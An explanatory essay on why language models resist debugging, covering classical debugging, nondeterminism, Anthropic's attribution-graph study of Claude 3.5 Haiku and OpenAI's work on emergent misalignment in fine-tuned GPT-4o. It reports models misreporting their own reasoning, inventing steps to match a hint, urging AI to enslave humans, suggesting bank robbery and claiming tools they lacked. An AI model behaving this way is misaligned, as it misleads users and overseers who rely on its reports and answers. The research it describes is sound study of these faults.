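# Why language models resist debugging, and how they are tested before release

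## How programs are debugged, and what is missing in a language model

Debugging means finding out why a computer program behaves wrongly and changing the program so that it stops. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is also a program, at least in the sense that it runs on a computer and turns an input into an output. It takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. But no programmer wrote the rules for choosing the next piece. Those rules lie in billions of numbers set by an automatic process called training. When a model gives wrong or harmful answers, its makers cannot look up the line of code responsible. Instead, they try inputs, judge the outputs, retrain the model and try again, doing as much of this as they can before release.

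### The debugging cycle

The word "bug" is loose. Ko, in *Debugging*, a chapter of a software engineering textbook, separates the defect (the wrong piece of program text) from the fault (a wrong internal state while the program runs) and the failure (behaviour that violates the requirements). A defect can sit in a program for years and do no harm if nobody ever supplies the input that sets it off. In everyday speech programmers say "bug" or "fault" for all of it. Getting rid of one takes five steps:

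1. Reproduce the fault: find an input that triggers it, and shrink that input to the smallest one that still does.
2. Locate it: narrow the search to the part of the program responsible.
3. Explain it: say why that part produces the wrong behaviour.
4. Repair it.
5. Test that the repair works and broke nothing else.

According to Zeller's *Scientific Debugging*, a diagnosis is a theory that must explain what the programmer has already observed and predict what will happen next, for instance that the failure will disappear after the fix.

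Take an online shop that gives 20 per cent off any order of ten or more mugs. A programmer writes:

```
def total(price, quantity):
    if quantity > 10:
        return price * quantity * 0.8
    return price * quantity
```

A customer orders ten mugs at 5 euros each, expects to pay 40 euros, pays 50 and complains. The programmer calls the function twice with a price of 5 and a quantity of 10, and gets 50 both times. Nine mugs cost 45 euros and eleven cost 44, both correct. So the error occurs at ten, and the only line containing that number is the comparison. It is true only for quantities above ten, but the shop's discount starts at ten. This explains all three prices, so the programmer predicts that replacing `>` with `>=` will lower the price of ten mugs to 40 euros and leave the other two prices unchanged. The programmer makes the change, runs the three cases and sees the predicted prices.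 The programmer then adds the case of ten mugs to the project's test suite as a regression test, which will fail if anyone reintroduces the mistake.

A programmer could skip the explanation and write `quantity > 9`, which passes the same three tests. If the shop later sold cloth by the metre, that condition would also give the discount on 9.5 metres. Ko cites a study of open-source operating systems in which developers who had never read the files they were changing made 27 per cent of the incorrect fixes.

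Debugging was quick because five conditions held. The shop had a specification, a statement of what the program should do. The pricing rule was separable, so the programmer could run it without the payment system and change it without affecting delivery dates. The code was readable because `>` has one published meaning. Runs were repeatable. Finally, the programmer could use arithmetic as a test oracle for the mugs. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour.

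### What tests cannot show, and when proof can

A program that prices three orders correctly may still misprice a fourth. Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. It has 2^54 possible inputs, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. A tester can only try a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical inputs.

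In the less quoted half of the argument, Dijkstra wrote that a tester can only sample a black box, so anyone who wants a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use the program's internal structure. The discount function is a small example. It uses one formula for quantities below ten and another for quantities of ten or more, so two short arguments are enough to show that it is correct for an unlimited number of orders.

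Programmers have carried this much further. They write the specification in a formal language and prove that the code meets it, and a separate program, a proof checker, examines every step of the proof. Donaldson (2026) reports in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that for seL4, an operating system kernel, 8,700 lines of C needed about 165,000 lines of proof. After the developers added one feature, updating the proof took about a person-year. The effort required is falling. Donaldson describes the best AI models of late 2025 as a step change in writing formal proofs, and because the checker examines the result, nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

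A checker cannot repair a bad specification, however. Hillel Wayne's essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* argues that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, not that the program is correct. If the shop's manager had meant "more than ten", the repaired function would charge the wrong price despite a flawless proof.

### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains a transformer using a toy customer-service agent, with numbers small enough to follow by hand.

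Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Each token becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes the vector at every position. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other positions. It compares the vector at one position with those at the same and earlier positions, turns the similarities into percentages, and uses them to take a weighted average. In the toy example, the input is "refund order please", and attention at the last position puts 31 per cent of the weight on "refund", 44 on "order" and 25 on "please". After many such steps, the vector at the last position reflects the whole input.

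The network's weights (which are different from the attention percentages) are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same for every input. The activations are the intermediate results for a particular input, and they change with every word.

At the end, the network multiplies the last vector by a final table of weights and so obtains one score for each token in the vocabulary. A formula named softmax turns the scores z into probabilities p:

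p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. The toy agent has four candidate tokens, each standing for an action, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.637 for looking up the order, 0.202 for escalating the case, 0.142 for asking a question and 0.019 for denying the request. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of looking up the order to 0.869, while a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.453 and raises the probability of denial to 0.079. The software then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next token. At temperature 0, it takes the token with the highest score.

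### Where the behaviour comes from

Before training, the weights are random and so is the output. In pre-training, the developers feed the network an enormous body of text and have it predict each next token. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct token more probable. This process repeats trillions of times, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. The article quotes the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg, who compares the result to a tomato plant whose gardener watered and weeded it but still cannot say how it works.

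A pre-trained model continues text. To make it answer questions politely, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further in the same way on a narrower set of examples, such as good replies to users. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. The score is the reward signal, and training raises whatever it measures, including qualities the designers did not intend to reward.

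Developers write the program that runs the training, choose the examples and design the reward, but nobody writes the model's behaviour directly. Developers therefore have no equivalent of the comparison in the discount function to edit. To change the behaviour, they change the data, the reward or the instructions in front of the user's text, and see what happens.

### The five conditions in a language model

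Repeatable runs are the condition that engineers can come closest to restoring. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the variation caused by random sampling, but hosted models still give varying answers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He sent an open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

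The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. The difference matters only when the top two tokens have almost the same score. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model running alone with the same model running in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 of 32,640 cases, and in all 62 the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart. A single changed token can change the rest of the response, because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it.

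Engineers can fix this if they accept slower service. When He used arithmetic routines that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, a batch of requests took 42 seconds with those routines and 26 without. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) therefore treats exact repeatability as an engineering problem that can be solved. But customers who rent access to a model can't control the batches, and most products sample on purpose, so reproducing a fault in practice often means measuring how frequently it occurs. The toy agent denies a refund request with probability 0.019. A tester who tried the same request fifty times would have a 38 per cent chance of never seeing a denial.

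A language model is harder to read than a program's source code. Its owner can print every weight and record every activation, but these numbers are not labeled, and even someone who knew them all could predict the answer to a new prompt only by running the model. Researchers can recover some of the meaning, for example by looking for features, which are directions among the activations that appear to represent something a person can name.

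Language models may also lack separable parts. Quanta Magazine describes models with many independent groups of components that do exactly the same job, and cases of "self-repair", in which researchers switched off one component and others took over its function. Researchers have also found strong evidence that a model stores a fact in one place, then changed its answer by editing a different place. If deleting the comparison from the discount function made the discount vanish, that would show that the discount depends on the comparison. A similar experiment on a language model can show no effect even when the deleted component normally performs the function being tested.

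This is why a failed test is so little help in finding the cause. In classical software, it points to a location in the code, as Terragni (2026) observes in *From Untestable to Testable*, while the root of a language model's error may lie somewhere in billions of parameters trained on data the tester has never seen. Sometimes developers can find the cause in the data instead. *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (Shbita, Gentile and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM model that was bad at filling in missing code in the middle of a file. Its suggestions were largely right, but the indentation was often off. The team traced this to training examples cut at logical boundaries in the code, so that the missing middle rarely began with an indent. They cut the examples at random points and trained again, and the share of single-line gaps that the model filled correctly at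 the first attempt rose from 0.15 to 0.72. The first figure comes from a finished chat model and the second from new training on its underlying base model, so the change in data may not account for the entire gain. Still, the team reproduced, explained and repaired the fault without examining the model's weights.

That case was easier than most because code either runs correctly or fails. Most of what people ask of a language model has no specification that separates correct output from failure. Ko notes that a defect exists only to the extent that the requirements are clear. A company can state that its model should be helpful and should take care with medical questions, but no procedure turns those words into a list of permitted outputs. Dijkstra's *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970) offers the partial answer that requirements can be exact without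 being complete. A developer can require that the output always be valid in some data format, and check it. Specifying more than that is difficult, even with help from AI. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, covers attempts to have language models translate plain instructions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. The translations were grammatical 96.1 per cent of the time but had the right meaning in only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of cases.

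Without a specification the oracle weakens too. The same question can have many acceptable answers, so correctness becomes "distributional rather than point-valued", as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) puts it. Testers have two main substitutes for a known right answer. One is metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between answers, such as whether the answer stays the same when a tester paraphrases the question. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 such tests on three models and found violations in 18 per cent of them on average. When the researchers examined 937 violations by hand, only about 62 per cent were real errors. In many of the rest, the paraphrase had changed the meaning or both answers were fine. The other substitute is to let a second language model judge. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviewed studies that use language models as oracles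 for software and found that just over half reach a verdict with no specification at all, which leaves little to support the verdict if someone disputes it.

Proof does not depend on sampling, but it needs a precise statement to prove and a structure that reduces the number of cases. Research on proofs about neural networks has mostly dealt with local robustness, the narrow property that a small change to an input leaves the output the same. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) adds that the field's standard language can express only linear arithmetic constraints on inputs and outputs, which excludes anything like "gives sound medical advice". Verification tools also run out of time or give uselessly loose answers beyond roughly ten million parameters, according to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), and large language models have billions.

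Checking every possible input instead is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 texts of twenty tokens, compared with about 10^16 inputs for Dijkstra's multiplier. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that any method that treats the model as a black box must, in the worst case, query it on every one of these texts. They propose converting the transformer into a simpler machine, a weighted automaton, for which good proof methods exist. Their conversion handles only one layer, while large models have dozens, and one of its steps evaluates the network on every text up to a chosen length, so the number of evaluations grows exponentially with that length.

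### Ordinary software is hard to debug as well

The discount function makes debugging conventional programs look easier than it usually is. Barr and colleagues note that most testers in industry have no formal specification or automatic oracle, and check results by hand. Programmers lose days to failures they cannot reproduce, and the search for a bug can cover billions of executed instructions. Formal proof remains rare outside a few well-known systems such as seL4.

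David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who spent twenty years as a software engineer, accepts all this in Scientific American's *How Does ChatGPT Think?* but still sees a difference. If a website drops in Google's rankings, someone at Google will have a good idea why, whereas nobody understands a language model that well, even among the people who built it. Bau made the comparison in 2024. It was already a little too stark by the following year, when Quanta Magazine described procedures researchers had identified inside models for simple tasks such as arithmetic, but it still holds for most behaviour.

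Programmers can still debug the code around the model in the usual way. A chatbot or an agent includes much ordinary software, called the harness, which assembles the input, interprets the output, calls other programs and retries when something fails. Hydari and Iqbal list ways such a system can fail without any change in the model: a database row is out of date, a web page has changed, or a parser misreads a valid output. Programmers can find these faults with breakpoints and logs. If they have recorded the exact text that went into and came out of the model, they can also tell whether to look for the fault in the harness.

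## How one model adds two numbers

Once a programmer knows that a wrong answer came from the model itself, they still have to find the part responsible and explain what it did. The best-known attempt to read a commercial model's computation in this way is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The paper traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model released in October 2024, answered particular prompts, including the sum 36 + 59. Haiku gets this sum right, so there was no fault to find, but addition is a good test of the method because people already know several ways to add and can recognise one when they see it.

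### Why a neuron is not a variable

In the discount function, `quantity` holds only the number of mugs. The nearest thing to a variable in a transformer is a neuron, a single unit in a block called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Each layer contains an MLP as well as attention, and the MLP processes one position at a time. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers coming in and, roughly speaking, passes the result on if it exceeds a threshold. Most neurons in language models are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things, so researchers can't just label each neuron and read off the computation.

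The leading explanation is superposition: a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how this can work. Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to record three features of a text: whether it mentions rain, whether it is in French and whether it quotes a price. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

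- rain = (1, 0)
- French = (−0.5, 0.87)
- price = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network records several features at once by adding their vectors. It reads a feature back by multiplying the stored vector by that feature's direction, number by number, and adding the products. For two directions of length 1, the result is the cosine of the angle between them, which is −0.5 at 120 degrees. Each active feature therefore adds 1 to its own reading and −0.5 to each of the others.

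| Features present | Stored vector | Rain reads | French reads | Price reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| rain, French | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| rain, French, price | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the network can recover the right answer by setting negative readings to zero. With two, it still identifies the right pair, but at half strength. With all three, the contributions cancel out. The scheme works well only if the features are sparse, meaning they rarely occur together.

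If the two stored numbers are neurons, the first is 1 for rain and −0.5 for both French and price. The second is 0 for rain and has opposite signs for French and price. Neither neuron has a meaning of its own, and someone who watched only the first could not tell French from price.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the networks stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, they stored all five as a pentagon. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so real models, which have thousands of dimensions, have room for a great many features with little interference.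 But the networks in these experiments were tiny and the data artificial, and Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear what would carry over to real models. Four years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still classes superposition as a hypothesis.

### Finding the features

If the hypothesis is right, the readable units of a model are directions. Researchers usually find these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first one's activations. It has far more units than the activations have dimensions, and it is trained to rebuild the activations accurately while keeping only a few units active at a time. Many of its units respond to something a person can name. By mid-2024, researchers were extracting features this way from models with billions of parameters.

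A sparse autoencoder shows which features are present at one point in the model, but not how one feature leads to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, therefore used a relative of it called a transcoder. A transcoder takes what goes into an MLP and learns to predict what comes out, so it imitates a step of the computation. Theirs is a cross-layer transcoder: each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Its training minimises

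Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖w_i‖ · a_i)

The first term measures how far the imitation ŷ is from the true MLP output y in each layer ℓ. The second penalizes the use of features. Here a_i is how strongly feature i is active, w_i is the set of weights through which it acts on later layers, and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. λ scales the penalty. For Haiku, this produced a transcoder with 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

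### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influenced one another and the output on one prompt. To make one, researchers first build a replacement model, in which the transcoder's features replace the MLP neurons. This model is only a rough copy of the original. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest cases.

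For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore make a local replacement model. At every layer they add back the difference between the imitation and the original, and they fix the attention percentages at their values from the original run. The output matches the original exactly, but only because of these corrections, which appear in the graph as "error nodes" and have no readable meaning.

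Next comes the tracing. With attention fixed, the influences on a feature simply add up. If a source feature s has activation a_s, and w is the weight connecting it to a target feature t, the edge between them is

A_(s→t) = a_s × w_(s→t)

For example, if a feature for "ends in 6" had an activation of 2 and a connecting weight of 0.4, it would contribute 0.8 to its target. A feature's input, before the threshold, is the sum of the contributions from all its incoming edges. Researchers can trace these contributions back from the output token to the words of the prompt.

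The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes those that contribute little to the output. The default setting removes about 90 per cent of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20 per cent. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain.

People then give each feature a label, such as "say a capital", after looking at passages of text in which it is active, the tokens it makes more likely and its neighbours in the graph. They also group features that do the same job on this prompt. Both steps depend on judgement. Even with addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature meant "the sum ends in 5" when it meant "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9".

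The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so researchers finish by testing it on that model. They suppress a group of features, or swap in another group, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. In one test, researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which in turn promoted "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento", as the graph predicted.

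### Two routes to 95

For 36 + 59, the graph shows parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another path determines the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates one for "the sum ends in 5". The paths combine near the end of the model, which outputs 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The companion paper's fuller diagram also includes a path of intermediate precision.

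The feature for the pair 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues give a reason why the model needs such entries. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. A feature that detected every pair of digits whose sum is 5 would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But together, those two sums have the same inputs as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the totals for the first two both exceed the threshold, at least one of the second two must as well, and the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The model can't get from digits to a general "sum is 5" feature in one step, so it recognises particular pairs first.

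The researchers checked the two paths by intervening in Haiku. Suppressing either the last-digit features or the size features left the other path mostly intact. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the answer changed to 98, which is still in the nineties but has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but the answer was 91. Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading much into the exact digits. The evidence that the two paths are separate is therefore stronger than the evidence for any precise account of how the model combines them.

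### The model's own account

The researchers also asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the graph shows a different one. The researchers traced the answer inside this longer conversation and found the same features, so the question had not prompted a different calculation.

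Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, and it learned to add because correct sums improved its predictions. Training did not require its explanations to match its method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a more worrying case, in which Claude had to compute the cosine of a large number. Claude claimed in its written reasoning to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When the prompt included a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint to invent suitable intermediate steps.

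When an ordinary program crashes, it can print a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running at the time. The system records this information as the program runs. When a model explains its own mistake, it generates more text. The explanation may be accurate, but a tester needs other evidence to tell whether it is.

### From one prompt to the next

An attribution graph describes one output token on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues limit their claims to specific examples and say that other mechanisms may be at work even in those. They could go further with addition because the problem is so regular. They charted when each feature was active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found the same kinds of feature throughout. This is strong evidence about sums in that range, but it doesn't show which sums Haiku gets wrong or what happens with longer numbers. The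 researchers list the link between accuracy and the structure of these circuits as an open question.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and the model completed the year of publication as 1995, which is the sum of 36 and 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the most likely year became 1998. Unlike the shop's pricing rule, the feature is therefore not separable, and altering it to repair a sum might also change the dates in a bibliography.

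In other cases a mechanism generalises less than its label suggests. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature active in all twelve. They also found that the model often selected a rhyme before it began a line of verse, but saw the features for this in only about half the poems they examined. A tester who has explained one failure therefore can't assume that similar prompts fail for the same reason.

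### What the method misses

Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. They say that even in these examples, their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, which the graphs show as error nodes. On one prompt, a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

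Holding the attention percentages fixed leaves another gap. Given a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that the model had drawn on the text near option B, but not why it had attended to that option instead of the others, which was what needed explaining. The graphs also normally leave out inactive features, which makes it hard to explain why a model did not do something, such as refuse a harmful request. Many of the faults that testers care about are of this kind.

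The work is also slow. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that getting a clear overall picture takes one to two hours when the method succeeds, and validating it takes additional time. At two hours each, tracing a thousand failed tests would take one person about a working year. The researchers had not applied the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, whereas current models may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

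The researchers therefore advise against relying on the method for safety audits. It might catch a problem by luck, but it would probably miss the computation that mattered, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence that a model is safe. Dijkstra got around the limits of testing by using a program's internal structure, but the researchers can see only a sample of the model's structure also.

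### Automating the work

Other groups have since taken up the method, and Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report several reimplementations. Anthropic released tools for open models in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The released library covers models of roughly one to four billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

Two papers from 2026 present ways to automate the steps that take the most human time. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* uses language models to label the features, and *ADAG* describes whole graphs automatically. A third paper from that year, *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, addresses the restriction to one output token. Its method traces selected tokens in a model's written reasoning and combines the results into a compact graph for each sentence. It aims to detect reasoning that does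 not match the internal computation.

Automation can reduce the work of tracing, but it adds another source of error and can't recover what the transcoder failed to capture. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human labels more reliable, though the human labels included the mistake about 6 and 9. Barez and colleagues warn that the field tends to check whether people find an explanation understandable more carefully than whether it is true of the model, which rewards persuasive explanations. A language model that writes fluent labels could make this problem worse.

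Researchers may also have been looking for the wrong units. *ADAG* cites a 2026 finding that circuits made of plain neurons are about as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features, so it may be possible to trace some behaviour without training a second network. But a short list of neurons is useful only if someone can say what each one does, and transcoder features scored well above neurons on automated measures of interpretability in the companion paper's comparison.

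### Can reverse engineering succeed?

The most direct challenge to Anthropic's reverse engineering, which tries to work out how a finished model functions without having its design, concerns the cross-layer transcoder. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests one on a small logical network whose workings the researchers already know. The transcoder can replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same output. The penalty on active features makes this more likely, since a shortcut needs no features for the steps in between. The researchers also report preliminary signs of the problem in real language models, where cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes imply sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

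Ameisen and colleagues had seen a mild form of this. On a prompt about Copenhagen, an ordinary transcoder showed a chain of seven steps through features for the city, while the cross-layer version collapsed the chain into the first layer. They considered this partly an advantage because shorter graphs are easier to read, but acknowledged the risk that the graph would then differ from the model. They use interventions on the model to guard against this. Some of these tests are weaker than they look because the procedure holds part of the model fixed, which guarantees some of the predicted effects. Changes in the final output are not guaranteed in this way, and the evidence for the two addition paths includes such changes. The order and number of steps within each path are less certain.

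A large model may have no complete description that a person could use. Barez and colleagues point out that many behaviours depend on representations spread across the network and on several redundant pathways, so showing that a set of components is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour is often hard. Lindsey and colleagues concede much of this. Their most consistent finding was that the mechanisms are complex, and they write that apparently only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe them faithfully.

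They still defend the project. They call the present method a stepping stone and expect something better to replace cross-layer transcoders. They compare themselves to biologists after the invention of the microscope, who learned a great deal about cells long before they had a theory of them. Others have set more modest goals. Barez and colleagues distinguish an "ambitious" programme, which seeks complete understanding, from a "pragmatic" one, which judges methods by their results on practical safety tasks. Hanna and colleagues welcome a shift towards using existing tools to gain practical insight.

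For debugging, the lower target may be enough. Programmers routinely repair software that they understand only in part, although they rely on its being divided into parts that they can treat separately. Barez and colleagues propose a measure that would settle the matter case by case, which they call debugging utility:

P(error fixed, given the explanation) − P(error fixed, without it)

The addition graph can't succeed on this measure, because the model got the sum right. A fairer test would be to start with a model that misbehaves and see whether knowing its features helps anyone fix it. Researchers tried this with a version of GPT-4o.

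## Finding and repairing a fault that fine-tuning put into GPT-4o

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 6,000 programming tasks. In each example, the assistant answered an ordinary request with code that contained a security hole, without warning the user. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the study, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful or malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time to a set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model never did. One answer, to a request for philosophical thoughts, suggested that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means at odds with what a model's makers and users want.

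When a program worked last week and fails today, a programmer compares the two versions and searches the lines that changed. A similar comparison was possible here, because the good and bad models differed only by a short round of fine-tuning. But fine-tuning had changed only the weights, which nobody can read, so a team at OpenAI compared the models' activations instead.

### Reproducing the fault

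*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from the original study by Betley's group. One paired the original requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither made the model broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone was apparently not enough, and it mattered whether the user had asked for it.

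The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions are asked. The 20 per cent figure comes from eight selected questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 6 per cent on a set of 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used 44 questions and a stricter grader in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The grader counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted something illegal or unethical; a wish for more power did not count. After fine-tuning on the team's own insecure code, GPT-4o had a misalignment score of 17.7 per cent. The team also wrote sets of wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and these raised the score more. Bad advice on health, cars,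 maths or science produced scores of 56 to 71 per cent, while correct answers in the same fields did not have this effect. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the original GPT-4o was asked for ten quick ways to make money and began with freelance work. After fine-tuning on bad advice about car maintenance, it began with robbing a bank.

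Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Some of that reasoning mentioned a "bad boy persona", which was a first hint about the cause.

### Comparing the model before and after

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with about 2.1 million features on activations from a middle layer of GPT-4o's pre-trained base model. To find features that might have caused the fault, they ran GPT-4o on the 44 questions before and after the bad fine-tuning, measured each feature's average activation in both versions, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.

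To find out which of the suspects mattered, they steered with the top 1,000. Steering replaces the activations a at every token with

a + α × d

where d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. If a feature helps cause the fault, adding it to the healthy model should produce bad answers, and subtracting it from the faulty model should reduce them. Strong steering can also reduce a model to nonsense, so the researchers limited α to values at which no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent.

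They ended up with ten features. The most powerful, tenth in the original ranking, was most active in quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal joking about his bombing raids. In chats it was most active when users tried to bypass a model's safety training by telling it to play an unruly character. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o raised the misalignment score from 0 to 57 per cent. Subtracting it almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but worked less well in the one trained on bad legal advice. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

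This suggests that fine-tuning strengthens a villainous or sarcastic kind of speaker, one of many that the model learned to imitate during pre-training. Strengthening that speaker makes insecure code and bad advice more probable, which the fine-tuning rewards, but it also changes what the model says about unrelated subjects. The explanation fits both steering tests, but no single feature accounts for the whole fault. Steering with the toxic persona produced many illegal recommendations and no factual errors, whereas models trained on bad advice made factual errors most of the time.

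OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the features that fine-tuning weakened most. The one that fell furthest is normally active at the token that opens each of the assistant's replies, and seems to represent ChatGPT's usual manner. Strengthening it again brought misalignment below 1 per cent in all the faulty models without making them incoherent. Restoring several other weakened features also reduced misalignment, but subtracting many of them from the original model had little effect. The weakened features seem to protect against the misalignment that the toxic persona drives.

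The rise in the toxic persona feature's activation also separated every misaligned fine-tuned model from every well-behaved one. Nine of the misaligned models are weaker evidence because the researchers had used them to rank the features, but the separation also held for models not used in the ranking.

More usefully, the feature could give an early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, clear misalignment appeared only once about a quarter of the health advice or three quarters of the code was bad. The feature's activation had already risen substantially when 5 per cent of the examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Similarly, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of cheating in programming tests scored zero on the 44 questions, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. Other tests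 did find problems with the version trained on cheating. For example, in 17.8 per cent of cases it confidently gave answers that would have required tools it didn't have, compared with 6.6 per cent for the model trained on honest solutions.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had an easy case. They already knew what the fault was, could trigger it at will and could compare the model with a version from shortly before the fault appeared.

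### From a difference to a cause

A feature can become more active without contributing to the fault. For example, fine-tuning on bad health advice might strengthen features for medical vocabulary that have no influence on whether an answer is malicious. The ranking can also miss an important feature whose average activation hardly changed. Steering would show which features contribute, but it requires sampling and grading many answers for each one, which would take too much computation for two million features.

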